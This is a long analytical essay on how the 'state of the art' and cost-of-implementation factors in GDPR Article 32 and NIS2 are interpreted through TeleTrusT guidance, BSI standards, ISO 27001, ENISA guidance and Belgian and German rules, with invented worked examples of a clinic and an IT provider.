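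TeleTrusT's safeguards are the anonymous review, the panel, and a commitment to publish its evaluations and open each update to public discussion. These should work fairly well against a vendor that exaggerates the merits of its own product, because its competitors are among the reviewers. They work less well against the interest all vendors share in having the state of the art include more kinds of product. CyberCompare notes that the 2025 edition in places goes far beyond what cyber insurers commonly require and beyond the controls in the international standard ISO 27002. One example is dark web monitoring, which is searching criminal marketplaces for an organisation's stolen data. The state of the art should be ahead of common practice, so this does not prove bias. But reviewers who have to pay for and run these measures would be a useful check.

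The guideline's structure partly resolves the conflict between its market-entry threshold and its demand for successful testing in practice. Market entry determines when a type of measure reaches the state of the art, while the testing requirement is one of the criteria for judging an individual product. Even after launch, a measure that hardly any expert recognises stays at the bottom of the chart. The conflict remains for the first product of a new type, because the type would count as state of the art on the day of the launch although the only product on sale had not passed the test. An organisation should then follow the stricter testing requirement, since it is installing a specific product.

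Some of TeleTrusT's other criteria concern the manufacturer, including whether its finances can support future versions of the product. Buyers have good reason to ask about this, but the criterion favours established vendors and is weak evidence of how well a product protects data today.

### Sector standards approved by the BSI

Until December 2025, section 8a of the BSI Act allowed operators of critical infrastructure, or their associations, to propose a security standard for their own sector. The BSI then decided whether the standard was suitable for meeting the legal duty. Sectors did not have to write one, but according to BSI's *Industry-specific security standards (B3S)*, operators audited against a recognised standard gained legal certainty about the state of the art required of them. The Federal Network Agency instead drew up the security catalogues for public telecommunications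 and energy networks.

The water and wastewater sector obtained the first approval, in August 2017. Its standard builds on the BSI's general catalogue, IT-Grundschutz, and adds requirements for waterworks. In draft guidance, the BSI told sectors to define the scope and goals of protection, assess their vulnerabilities, analyse the risks, and derive suitable measures from that analysis. According to TeleTrusT, the guidance made the operator's costs a primary consideration in deciding whether a measure was adequate. An approved standard therefore describes what is appropriate for a sector given the cost, whereas TeleTrusT's ratings leave cost out. Compliance with such a standard is good evidence that an operator met its duty as a whole, but weaker evidence that it used the best technology available.

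TeleTrusT complains that it remains unclear how the water sector selected its measures and what criteria the BSI used to approve them. The complaint has some force, because the draft guidance covered procedure, topics and level of detail but not why the BSI found a given measure strong enough. Clear criteria matter because, as Schmitz observed, industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what their members already do.

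Approval is also temporary. According to the BSI's *FAQ on preparing an industry-specific security standard (B3S)*, the agency usually finds a standard suitable for three years. After that the finding lapses, and auditors can rely on an outdated standard only to a limited extent. The BSI can withdraw its finding earlier if the standard no longer meets the state of the art. Even while the finding is valid, operators must check for themselves that the measures are up to date. Auditors accept these standards as a sector's version of the state of the art, but the standards belong to their authors, and the BSI acknowledges that some operators may not have access to them.

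Germany's law implementing NIS2 extensively revised the BSI Act, according to the law firm SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026), and the BSI has since drafted new rules on how operators prove compliance. Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, describes the draft in its response, *Anforderungen nach § 39 Absatz 2 BSIG* (2026). Auditors could no longer rely solely on an approved sector standard. They would have to cover basic requirements and those specific to critical infrastructure, the sector and the individual operator. This would reduce the legal certainty that the BSI had offered.

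The draft would also let operators use existing certificates as part of their evidence only if their sector has an approved standard. Bitkom objects that this could make voluntary sector standards compulsory in practice and would disadvantage sectors that never wrote one. The objection is persuasive, because a certificate's value for an operator's security does not depend on whether its trade association has written a standard. Bitkom's response also shows how flexible the term "state of the art" is. It says the draft falls behind the state of the art because it hardly refers to recognised auditing standards, and goes beyond it because it excludes auditors from the operator's own corporate group.

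### Grundschutz++ and the state-of-the-art library

IT-Grundschutz, the catalogue behind the water standard, runs to about 4,000 pages and 1,100 measures, according to CyberCompare. Federal authorities have had to apply it since 2017, but Bitkom (2026) complained in July that they had still not done so everywhere. The BSI is now replacing it with Grundschutz++, a set of machine-readable files published online in the Stand-der-Technik-Bibliothek, or "state-of-the-art library". According to the BSI, the library provides its rules and guidelines and is being expanded step by step.

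The new format lets audit software automatically check an organisation's computer settings against the requirements. HiSolutions (2026), a security consultancy, points out that each release also preserves a particular version of the rules and that users can trace every change. This could help in a dispute over an old incident, since both sides could establish exactly what the BSI recommended at the time. They could not use the library to establish what vendors were selling then, because despite its name it records the agency's requirements, which may lag behind the market.

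The BSI also uses "state of the art" in a different sense. heise online's *Excel spreadsheet instead of Word lists* reported that the design the BSI presented in October 2024 sorted requirements into five levels. The lowest contained steps that anyone can take, the fourth was "state of the art", and the fifth was for increased protection needs. The fifth level is therefore stronger protection for more sensitive systems, whereas the level above the state of the art in the three-level test is the latest science. TeleTrusT's definition would also count fifth-level protection as state of the art if an organisation can already buy it.

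Accounts differ on who must follow Grundschutz++. Puppe, in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*, writes that it is mandatory for every organisation in the two NIS2 classes. Reinhardt (2026), a consultant at HiSolutions, says that it binds the federal administration from 1 January 2026 and is only a reference standard for businesses. Reinhardt's account is more convincing because the provision that sets businesses' security duty requires them to comply with the state of the art but does not mention Grundschutz. An earlier heise online report also described the new version as the basis for security in the federal administration. A company can use Grundschutz++ as evidence of what the BSI considers good security, but it may choose another way to comply.

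The transition was still under way in late 2026. A preview appeared on GitHub on 29 September 2025, according to the software vendor Orbiq. The BSI released the catalogue on 1 January 2026 and then a first guide to the method, intended only for pilot projects. Puppe's *Grundschutz++* still described the guide as very incomplete in May. Oppelt's *Grundschutz++*, a presentation by a BSI official, scheduled the pilot phase to end in September and the finished method to be published in October. Certification under the new version is due to begin on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 organisations could be certified only under the old one. Oppelt's timetable allows certification under the old version until October 2031.

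Businesses lack answers to specific questions. In August 2026, TeleTrusT (2026) sent the BSI a list of its members' questions about NIS2. One concerned zero trust systems that check a user before granting access but then leave a direct and largely permanent connection open between the user's device and the target system. Members asked how the BSI assesses such designs and whether critical systems need further isolation. TeleTrusT's guideline had included zero trust since the previous year, but members could not tell from a general rating of the technology which version would satisfy the BSI.

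## ISO 27001 and other standards as reference points

An organisation that cannot tell from a general rating whether its security is good enough may seek a certificate instead. The best-known standard for this purpose is ISO/IEC 27001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Neither Article 32 of the GDPR nor Article 21 of NIS2 mentions it, and the legal weight of a certificate differs between countries. In Belgium, a suitable certificate creates a presumption that an organisation has met its NIS2 security duties, while the German authorities have treated a certificate as only part of the proof.

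### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard. According to ISO, an organisation that conforms to it has put in place a system to manage security risks. The current text, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022), sets out how to build that system but leaves most decisions about its content to the organisation.

The organisation starts by setting the scope, meaning the activities and systems that the management system covers. It must consider its circumstances, the requirements of customers and regulators, and its links with other organisations. But it may choose a narrow scope, so a software company, for example, can certify its hosting department and leave out its sales offices.

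Within that scope, the organisation assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information, and estimates the consequences and realistic likelihood of each event. It also names an owner for each risk.

Next, the organization chooses its controls, the measures that reduce these risks. It may design them itself or take them from any source, but it must compare them with the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, gives reasons for them, states whether each is already in place, and explains why any Annex A controls were left out. The risk owners then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

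To claim conformity, the organisation must then measure its results, carry out internal audits, have top management review the system, and correct failures. According to the standard's introduction, outsiders can use the document to assess whether an organisation is able to meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

The controls in the annex are also broad. The cryptography control calls for rules on the effective use of cryptography but does not specify an algorithm. The login control calls for "secure authentication technologies and procedures" that follow the organisation's own access policy, but does not mention multi-factor authentication.

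### A certified company without multi-factor authentication

Suppose a company with 90 employees manages IT systems for other businesses. Its technicians work from home and reach the customers' systems through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the company's network. They log in with only a password. The company requires long passwords and locks an account after five wrong guesses.

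In its risk assessment, the company rates the theft of a technician's password as unlikely and the resulting risk as medium. Its own criteria allow it to accept medium risks, and the head of operations signs off on this one. The company lists secure authentication as implemented in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor finds that the company has followed every step, and it receives its certificate. An attacker who tricks one technician into revealing a password can still get into every customer's systems.

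The company's login falls below the state of the art, since many vendors sell multi-factor authentication and it protects an account better than a password alone. It probably also breaches NIS2. *NIS2 Update*, a briefing by Kerr-Shaw, Werry and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes a duty that becomes more specific at each level of the rules. Article 21 lists multi-factor authentication among its minimum topics. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, the Commission's detailed rules for digital businesses, requires several authentication factors, depending on how sensitive the system is. ENISA advises companies to enforce them on internet-facing systems such as email, remote desktops and VPNs.

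A good auditor might well have caught this. Annex A also has a control for identifying the laws that apply to an organisation and keeping its approach to meeting them up to date. IT service providers of this size fall under the Implementing Regulation, so the auditor could have asked how a password alone meets its requirement for several factors. But if the company were a private clinic subject only to the GDPR, the auditor would have found just the words "state of the art" and no rule about logins. A certificate is therefore least informative when the law is least specific, even though organisations need more guidance in those cases.

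A certificate can also mislead in simpler ways. The missing measure may be outside the certified scope, for instance in a sales office whose network connects to the hosting department. The organisation may also have listed a control as necessary but not yet introduced it, which is allowed if the Statement of Applicability discloses this. A customer who sees only the certificate would not learn about either problem.

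### Evidence, factor or presumption

How much a standard helps an organisation in a dispute depends on the standard's legal role. It can be evidence of good practice, a factor the law requires organisations to weigh, or the basis of a presumption of conformity.

Any organisation can offer a certificate as evidence, and the authority investigating it decides how much the certificate proves. If a hospital is investigated after a data leak, its certificate may be good evidence that it assessed its risks and trained its staff, but very weak evidence that its encryption was strong enough.

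Article 21 of NIS2 lists relevant standards separately from the state of the art. An entity therefore has to consider the standards for its field, although it may depart from them for good reasons. The separate listing also suggests that meeting a standard is not the same as reaching the state of the art.

The GDPR is narrower, because Article 32 mentions only approved codes of conduct and certifications. "Approved" means that a data protection authority or the EDPB has approved the code or the certification criteria under the GDPR's own procedure. ISO 27001 certificates fall outside that procedure, so they count only as ordinary evidence under Article 32.

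A presumption of conformity is much stronger because it shifts the burden of proof. The authority must show that the organisation's security was not appropriate, rather than the organisation having to show that it was. Neither Article 32 of the GDPR nor Article 21 of NIS2 creates a presumption for any standard, but national law may do so for NIS2.

In its guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that standards, best practices and codes of conduct can help a controller find appropriate measures, but the controller still has to check that they suit its own use of the data. Recognised standards and certifications "may play a role" in indicating the state of the art. Controllers should take them into account where they provide a high level of protection that meets or exceeds the legal requirements, so industry recognition alone does not make a weak standard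 the benchmark.

The guidelines also describe proof beyond a certificate. Controllers should be able to show that their measures have the intended effect. The Board suggests indicators such as expert assessments or the rate of false alarms, but a controller can instead explain why it considers its measures effective. The company with the password-only VPN could document its management system extensively, but it would struggle to explain why a password was enough.

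### ENISA's guidance on NIS2

ENISA has tried to connect standards with the law requirement by requirement. Moulinos and Theocharidou (2025), in *Technical Implementation Guidance*, wrote version 1.0 for ENISA, which published it on 26 June 2025. It explains Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 and addresses the businesses which that regulation covers:

- operators of internet infrastructure, such as domain name services, top-level domain registries and content delivery networks;
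- cloud and data centre providers;
- companies that manage IT or security for others;
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks;
- trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and similar proofs.

Other organisations may use it as a source of ideas. Kerr-Shaw and colleagues expect it to influence what regulators demand outside the digital sectors too.

The guidance follows the regulation's 13 headings, from security policy to physical security. It reprints each legal requirement and usually adds advice on meeting it, examples of evidence and sometimes further tips. For example, the regulation requires relevant employees to acknowledge the company's security policy, and ENISA suggests a signed document or a digital confirmation. Kerr-Shaw and colleagues report that the evidence for multi-factor authentication includes configuration logs. Unlike a Statement of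 Applicability, which records what the company has decided, such logs show how a system actually works, so they would have exposed the password-only VPN at once.

ENISA also publishes a spreadsheet that maps each requirement to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, to the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards institute NIST, to two European technical documents, and to national frameworks. A company that already follows one of these can use the mapping to save work by reusing its existing policies and looking for gaps. But Moulinos and Theocharidou warn against reading the mapping as "a measure of equivalency". It identifies related passages without assessing whether a standard fully covers the legal requirement. For example, a company could match the legal rule on multi-factor authentication to ISO's control on secure authentication and wrongly conclude that it had met the rule.

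The advice, examples and tips are not binding. Following all of them does not prove compliance, and a company can comply by other methods. ENISA lets national authorities decide how much of the listed evidence to request, but it considers a demand for all of it "a very strict approach to supervision". Bird & Bird's *EU* nevertheless describes the guidance as a useful framework for showing good faith. This seems right, but good faith protects a company less than a presumption of compliance would, because the authority can still find the measures inadequate.

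The guidance calls for regular reviews because standards and national frameworks keep changing. So far ENISA has mainly updated the mapping spreadsheet, and its page for the guidance now offers version 1.2 (ENISA, 2025). In October 2026, ENISA's *Publications* list still featured the 2025 guidance and showed no successor.

### Belgium's presumption of conformity

ENISA's guidance allows companies to prove compliance through national frameworks equivalent to the regulation's requirements, and Belgium has built its supervision around such a framework. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium*, which the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) updated in January 2026, a royal decree recognises two frameworks, ISO/IEC 27001 and CyberFundamentals (CyFun). CyFun is the CCB's free catalogue of measures, which draws on ISO 27001, the NIST framework and other common standards.

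CyFun has a starting level called Small and three assurance levels called Basic, Important and Essential. The CCB compared the measures with profiles of successful attacks and concluded that Basic can mitigate 82% of the attacks, Important 94% and Essential 100%. High percentages are to be expected because the CCB designed CyFun around the main attacks it had identified, and they do not show how well the measures would work against new attacks.

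Essential entities in Belgium must undergo regular assessment and can choose one of three routes. Those already subject to the law when it took effect in October 2024 have the following deadlines.

| Route | By 18 April 2026 | By 18 April 2027 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyFun | Independent verification at Basic or Important level | Important verification or Essential certification, if the entity's risk assessment calls for that level | Yes |
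| ISO/IEC 27001 | Scope and Statement of Applicability sent to the CCB | Certificate from a body that the CCB has authorised | Yes, under conditions |
| Inspection by the CCB | Self-assessment under CyFun, or ISO security policy, scope and Statement of Applicability | Report on progress | No |

Important entities do not have to undergo regular assessment but may volunteer for it. An entity may also use another standard. It then gets no presumption of conformity and must use a table mapping its measures to CyFun or ISO 27001 to show inspectors that it applies everything the law requires.

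The conditions on the ISO route remove much of the freedom companies have that makes an ordinary certificate hard to interpret. The certified scope must include the whole organisation's networks and information systems, so a company cannot certify only its hosting department. A parent company's certificate does not cover a subsidiary unless its scope includes the whole subsidiary. The certificate must also cover all the minimum measures in the Belgian NIS2 law. Brand Compliance, a certification company, adds that the Statement of Applicability must show measures equivalent to the CyFun level indicated by the organisation's risk analysis. It also mentions a narrow exception to the scope rule for office and industrial systems that are demonstrably separate, but the CCB's answers on scope do not include this exception.

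An ISO 27001 certificate therefore counts as proof of compliance in Belgium only if the organisation has given up its free choice of scope and matched its controls to an outside list. The company with the password-only VPN might have kept an ordinary certificate, but it would probably have had much more trouble meeting the Belgian requirements.

The presumption holds only "until proven otherwise", and inspectors can check an essential entity at any time. An entity may choose a lower CyFun level than its legal category suggests if its risk analysis justifies this. It does not need permission, but inspectors can challenge the choice later. Because the presumption comes from the Belgian NIS2 law, it does not settle whether the organisation has also met Article 32 of the GDPR.

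Even within the CCB, opinions of ISO 27001 are mixed. In the 2026 slides *Beyond ISO/IEC 27001*, De Paepe argues that certification proves that a management system exists, "not that operational safeguards work in real attacks". This calls for some caution, because De Paepe works for the CCB's certification authority and the slides promote CyFun as the better choice. Still, the criticism accurately describes what auditors have to check under the standard. It also applies in part to CyFun, because an assessor who verifies that a measure is in place has not necessarily seen it withstand an attack.

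### Certificates as partial proof in Germany

Under the German critical infrastructure rules that applied until December 2025, an operator could use an ISO 27001 certificate as part of its proof of compliance. According to the BSI's *Use of an existing ISO 27001 certificate as part of documentation*, the audit had to cover the whole critical service, including any outsourced parts. The operator also had to judge risks by their effect on the public. For example, if a failure would cut off water to thousands of homes, a waterworks could not rate it as minor just because the lost revenue would be small.

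The most important condition was that an operator could not accept a risk if state-of-the-art precautions against it were possible and appropriate, and buying insurance was no substitute. The operator also had to report as security deficiencies any safeguards it had planned but not yet introduced. Under ISO 27001, the organisation sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, and a planned control can remain in the plan. If the company with the password-only VPN had been a German operator of critical infrastructure, its head of operations could not have accepted the risk of a stolen password.

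The BSI wrote these conditions for section 8a of the old act. Their logic should still apply, since the new German law also requires organisations to comply with the state of the art, but the detailed rules on proof are changing. According to the *Checkliste nach NIS-2-Kriterien* (2025) from Bavaria's state office for IT security (Landesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik), operators of critical installations must prove every three years, through audits, tests or certifications, that they have taken the required measures. Other entities must keep evidence, and the authorities can order them to provide similar proof. The checklist mentions ISO 27001 only as a possible next step for organisations that want a management system, and attaches no presumption of compliance to it.

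Belgium's approach gives organisations more certainty, but Germany's stays closer to the legal standard. A Belgian assessor checks whether an organisation has the measures on a list, whereas the German condition on accepted risks requires someone to ask whether a better measure exists, even one not on a list. The Belgian presumption is still compatible with Article 21, because an inspector can rebut it by showing that the listed measures were not enough. It is unclear whether inspectors will often do so, as the last certification deadlines have not yet passed.

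### Do standards lag behind the state of the art?

Many standards describe measures that have already proved themselves. Committees write them by consensus and are unlikely to agree on a measure that only leading experts recommend. By the time they publish a standard, vendors may be selling something better. On this view, a standard records the generally accepted rules of technology, which the EDPB's guidelines call "more established" than the state of the art. TeleTrusT also puts many organisational standards at that level. An organisation that only follows the standard, even fully, would then fall short of the benchmark in Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of NIS2.

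The dates give this argument some support. Nine years passed between the second edition of ISO/IEC 27001 (2013) and the third (2022), with only two technical corrections in between. CyFun draws on existing standards, so it may have the same delay.

ISO 27001 is a poor example of a standard that lags behind technology, because it contains little technology that could go out of date. Its requirement for "secure authentication" was sensible in 2022 and will still be sensible when nobody uses passwords. Its weakness is that it does not specify how secure the authentication must be. Standards that do specify this, by naming an algorithm or a key length, go out of date. It is therefore hard for a standard to be both specific enough to test a measure against and general enough to last.

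Not every standard falls below the state of the art, since a new edition may require measures that most organisations have yet to adopt. Belgium slightly reduces the delay by recognising ISO 27001 without naming an edition, so the latest one always applies. Where a standard sits relative to the state of the art depends on its content, which is why the EDPB writes only that standards "may" indicate it.

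Defenders of standards can also reply that a benchmark is of little use if nobody knows in advance what it requires. An organisation with a list of measures can plan a budget, divide the work and know when it has finished, whereas one that has to find the most effective measure on the market never knows when it is done. Auditors also need a clear requirement. They can check from configuration logs whether a VPN requires a second factor, but they would need to survey the market to judge whether it uses the best available login method.

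Small organisations benefit most from this. A food wholesaler with 60 employees and one IT specialist cannot compare competing security products every few months. CyFun gives it free instructions for each measure, a self-assessment tool and levels that match its risk. CCB guidance treats the Basic level as proportionate for certain chemical companies because a failure of their services would have limited effects on society. The guidance also recommends that organisations under NIS2 contractually require their suppliers to hold a label or certificate, which could spare a small supplier from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. ISO 27001 is less suitable for small firms because it also requires internal audits and management reviews.

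The reply is convincing for ordinary risks. The Bavarian checklist describes the measures NIS2 requires as long-established best practices, such as installing software updates promptly. The difference between the generally accepted rules and the state of the art hardly matters for an organisation that does not yet take these measures, but it matters more for a hospital or an IT provider that already has the basic measures in place and faces capable attackers.

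These organisations can combine the two approaches by meeting a standard first and then applying the German condition to the risks they have accepted. For each accepted risk, they would ask whether a better measure is commercially available and whether it would be appropriate. An IT provider with 90 employees could hardly research the market for all 93 controls in Annex A, but it could do so for the five or six risks that its managers have formally accepted.

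## What the cost factor permits and what it does not

Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of NIS2 both let an organisation consider the cost of implementation when choosing security measures, but neither specifies how much weight the organisation may give it. Regulators and lawyers have suggested at least three answers, which can lead to opposite results for the same organisation.

### What counts as a cost

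Paragraph 23 of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 25 defines cost as "resources in general, including time and human resources". A clinic that introduces a new login system can therefore count the licence fee, the hours its IT specialist spends installing the system and the time doctors lose in training. The paragraph does not mention operation and maintenance, but they should count too because Article 25 applies for as long as the processing continues. Bank of Cyprus' *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a summary that seems to describe the 2019 consultation draft, includes continued maintenance.

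The same summary also includes potential GDPR fines among the costs. The final paragraphs on cost do not mention fines, which is sensible because a fine is a cost of failing to implement a measure. If organisations included fines in the calculation, people's protection would depend partly on how strictly the local authority enforces the law.

The cost of complying with NIS2 also includes more than purchase prices. *Technical and methodological requirements referred to in Article 2 of this Regulation* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the annex to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, requires a company's security policy to include a commitment to provide the necessary staff, money, processes, tools and technologies.

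It is less clear whether organisations must consider cost or are merely allowed to. The EDPB writes that controllers "may" take cost into account but are obliged to keep up with the state of the art. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR and its nearly identical Article 32, has taken both positions. *A guide to data security* (2023) says organisations should take account of technological development and are "also able to consider" cost, while the ICO's *Encryption* page says they "must" consider both. The EDPB's reading makes more sense, because an organisation that ignores cost and buys more protection than it needs does not put anyone's data at risk.

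### The EDPB's limit on cost arguments

Under paragraph 24 of the guidelines, a controller does not have to spend a disproportionate amount if less demanding but effective measures exist. But cost is a factor in deciding how to implement data protection by design, "rather than a ground to not implement it". Under paragraph 25, the chosen measures must prevent violations of the data protection principles "independent of cost", and controllers should manage their overall costs so that they can implement all the principles. For example, a company cannot spend its whole budget on encryption and then cite a lack of money as its reason for not deleting old data.

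These paragraphs interpret Article 25. The EDPB does not expressly extend them to Article 32, but there are good reasons to do so. Both articles list the same factors, and the EDPB describes a "coherent risk based approach" that covers both. Security is also one of the principles that Article 25 is meant to implement, so a controller with inadequate security will usually have a problem under both articles. Article 25 does not bind processors, but a more lenient rule for them would be odd. The ICO explains that a controller's contract must require the processor to take the same security measures that the controller would have to take itself.

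The security principle in Article 5 requires only "appropriate security". If cost helps determine what is appropriate, a rule that security must be appropriate "independent of cost" is circular.

Article 32 partly solves this, because it ties the level of security to the risk. This suggests that cost affects only the choice of measures to reach that level. Recital 83, which the ICO's *What's required under the UK GDPR* quotes, is less strict because it relates cost to the risks, so cost seems to help set the level itself. A recital cannot override an article, but setting the level without considering cost would be hard in practice, because no measure removes a risk entirely and an organisation that ignored cost would not know when to stop adding measures.

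The EDPB's limit is therefore best understood as setting a minimum level of protection. An organisation can consider cost when deciding how much further to reduce a risk that is already tolerable, but cost cannot justify leaving people exposed to an intolerable risk.

### Three readings and one clinic

Suppose a psychiatric clinic with 55 employees keeps 8,000 patient files on its own server. It has basic protections and now wants to detect intruders. For €10,000 a year, it can buy software that alerts its only IT specialist, who works office hours. For €60,000 a year, a security company would run the same software and respond to alerts day and night. The chance that someone steals all the files in a given year is 4% with the software alone and 1% with the service. The clinic can spend at most €40,000 a year on the project. The figures are invented.

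If cost is only a **tie-breaker**, an organisation may choose the cheaper of two equally effective measures, but cost has no other role. The clinic would have to buy the service even at ten times the price, because it is more effective than the software. The EDPB's guidelines come closest to this view because they put effectiveness first. Van Bael & Bellis' *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a law firm's summary that also seems to cover the consultation draft, adds that simple, low-cost solutions can be as effective as expensive ones. But paragraph 24 of the EDPB's guidelines only requires the cheaper measure to be "effective", not equally effective. The tie-breaker reading would also make the cost factor almost irrelevant, since two measures rarely work equally well.

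**Cost weighed against the risk reduced.** The clinic compares the extra €50,000 with the harm it would prevent. The service lowers the annual chance of a theft by three percentage points, so it spares an average of 0.03 × 8,000 = 240 patients a year, at about €208 each. It is worth its price if a theft would do the average patient more than €208 of harm. That is easy to believe when the files contain psychiatric notes that a thief could use for blackmail. It would be less obvious if they contained only names and appointment times.

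The result also depends on whose losses the clinic counts. If a theft would cost the clinic itself €300,000, the service saves it an average of only 0.03 × €300,000 = €9,000 a year and looks like a waste of money. If a theft would also do €500 of harm to each of the 8,000 patients, the service prevents an average of 0.03 × 8,000 × €500 = €120,000 of harm to patients a year. Under the GDPR, the clinic has to count this harm, because Article 32 concerns risks to individuals' rights and freedoms.

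Recital 83 supports this reading most clearly. The ICO's *Security outcomes* also lists cost alongside the severity and likelihood of the risks as a basis for decisions, and Schmitz accepts that high costs can justify falling below the state of the art. The main weakness of such a calculation is that nobody knows the real probabilities, and the GDPR does not assign a monetary value to distress. An average can also hide the catastrophic harm that exposure would cause a few patients. The clinic should therefore use the calculation to check its reasoning, not as proof that it has complied.

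On one reading, cost is measured against the organisation's means. The clinic cannot pay €60,000, so the software would be enough. A hospital group with the same files would have to buy the service. This reading has some support in a non-binding opinion by Giovanni Pitruzzella, an Advocate General who advised the EU's Court of Justice. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) reports that, in a case about a data theft from the Bulgarian revenue agency, he favoured balancing the interests of the people affected against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity.

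The ICO's guidance also refers to an organisation's circumstances, but it requires measures to suit the risk as well. It mentions the number of staff, and how much personal data they can access, as part of assessing that risk. *Security outcomes* states more explicitly that the outcomes an organisation has to achieve "remain constant" whatever its size, and only the way it achieves them differs. The EDPB likewise applies Article 25 to both small businesses and multinational companies.

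Letting an organisation's budget determine its security duties would also give patients of a poor clinic less protection for the same kind of information, and it would let a company reduce those duties by moving sensitive data to a subsidiary with little money.

Weighing cost against risk fits Article 32 best. It gives the cost factor a real function, which the tie-breaker reading does not, and it does not make a patient's protection depend on the clinic's finances. An organisation's resources can still affect how it reaches the required level of security, for example whether it employs a security specialist or hires one for a few hours a week.

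### Size and burden under NIS2

With 55 employees, the clinic is just above the usual NIS2 threshold and would also be an important entity. NIS2 does not cover most smaller organisations, so the size factor mainly distinguishes medium-sized entities from large ones.

Figures in Schreiber (2026), *Das neue BSIG 2025 bringt neue Cybersicherheitspflichten für unzählige Branchen*, help explain why size matters. The German legislature expects the new rules to cover about 30,000 entities, compared with roughly 1,200 registered operators of critical infrastructure before. The newly covered entities include watchmakers and manufacturers of fairy lights. Few of these companies are critical on their own, and Schreiber compares the approach to fire protection, which limits how far damage can spread. It would make little sense to expect a maker of fairy lights to spend as much on security as a power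 company.

Recital 81 of NIS2 seeks to avoid a disproportionate financial and administrative burden by requiring measures to be proportionate to the risks, not to the organisation's means. Size is also different from wealth, since a trading platform with 60 employees may be very profitable while a hospital with 2,000 may be in debt. Size is partly a measure of risk, because a small entity usually serves fewer people. NIS2 therefore gives a small organisation a better argument about cost than the GDPR does, but it does not make lack of money a defence.

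In Germany, a small subsidiary may not count as small because, according to Schreiber, a company usually has to include the staff and turnover of its whole group when it checks the size thresholds, unless it makes its own basic decisions about its IT. This rule determines whether the law covers a company and in which class. It does not directly govern proportionality, but a subsidiary that runs on its parent's systems would struggle to argue that it has only its own resources.

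The annex to the Implementing Regulation makes specific concessions. Depending on its size, a company can give security tasks to employees who also have other jobs. If it is too small to find a reviewer outside the reviewed staff's chain of command, it must guarantee impartiality in another way. In both cases the company must still do the task but can organise it differently. The annex goes further on monitoring, which a company may carry out continuously or at intervals, "subject to business capabilities". This is the best textual support for considering an organisation's means, and the clinic faces almost the same choice. But the annex binds only digital businesses, so the clinic could cite it merely as a comparison.

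### Expected benefit and the consequences of failure

The laws also differ in what an organisation must compare the cost with. The German entries in the table come from the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/1501*, the government's bill for the law that implemented NIS2.

| Provision | What an organisation compares with the cost | Role of size |
|---|---|---|
| Article 32 GDPR, with recital 83 | Risks to people and the nature of their data | Not named |
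| Article 21 NIS2, with recital 81 | Risks to systems and services, including effects on society | A factor in proportionality |
| Annex to Regulation 2024/2690 | Expected benefit | Affects how companies organise some tasks |
| Section 30 of the German bill | Exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents | A factor in proportionality |
| Section 31 of the German bill, for critical installations | Consequences of a failure or impairment | Not named |

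Under the annex, companies must consider "the cost of implementation in relation to the expected benefit" when they identify and prioritise measures. They must also consider their risk assessment, evidence of how well their measures work, the classification of their assets, and an analysis of how disruptions would affect their business. The annex does not specify whose benefit counts, but Article 21 includes the societal and economic impact of incidents. A cloud provider therefore has to count the harm to its customers, even though the business analysis might lead it to count only its own losses. If it decides that a measure is not worth the cost, it must record why it accepts the remaining risk, and its management or another accountable person must approve this.

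The German bill sets a stricter rule for critical installations. Measures beyond the usual level of protection still count as proportionate if the effort is not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. The provision does not mention how likely the failure is.

This difference can change the result. Suppose a failure at a waterworks would cause €20 million of damage, and a measure costing €200,000 a year would reduce the annual chance of a failure from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is 0.005 × €20 million = €100,000 a year, half the cost. A company applying the annex's wording would have a reasonable argument against the measure. Under section 31, the operator would compare €200,000 with €20 million and would probably have to adopt it. Likelihood must still count for something, since section 30 lists it and a measure against a practically impossible event would hardly be suitable.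 But a small probability gives the operator of a critical installation a much weaker reason to reject a measure than it gives other entities.

The bill also requires these operators to use systems that detect attacks. It applies the same comparison of effort and consequences to those systems, so a waterworks can consider cost when choosing a system but must still have one.

### When an organisation cannot afford adequate security

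If cost cannot excuse inadequate protection, an organisation that cannot afford adequate protection should arguably not process the data. Paragraph 25 of the EDPB's guidelines points to this conclusion, which is right for optional data. A shop that cannot protect its customers' dates of birth, for example, can stop collecting them.

The clinic cannot treat patients without records, and closing it would harm the people the GDPR is supposed to protect. Instead, it could engage a processor that has the resources or expertise it lacks, as the ICO suggests for organisations in this position. A hosting company, for example, can spread the cost of round-the-clock monitoring over hundreds of customers. The ICO also notes that organisations can often implement encryption "at little or no cost", so the clinic could not cite its budget to justify leaving its laptops unencrypted.

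The clinic can also reduce the amount of data at risk. Suppose 6,000 of its 8,000 files belong to former patients, and it moves them to encrypted drives kept offline in a safe. With the cheaper software, a thief now has a 4% chance of stealing 2,000 files, which exposes an average of 80 patients a year. The expensive service would have left a 1% chance of losing all 8,000 files, which also averages 80 patients a year. As long as the drives stay secure, the clinic gets the same average protection for the price of the software and a few drives, which would satisfy even the tie-breaker reading.

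If the risk is still too high after all this, the objection is correct. According to the ICO, an organisation whose planned measures do not reduce a high risk to an acceptable level must consult the regulator before it starts processing. A lack of money does not remove this requirement. A clinic that already holds the files would have to change how it works, for instance by sharing its IT with a larger hospital.

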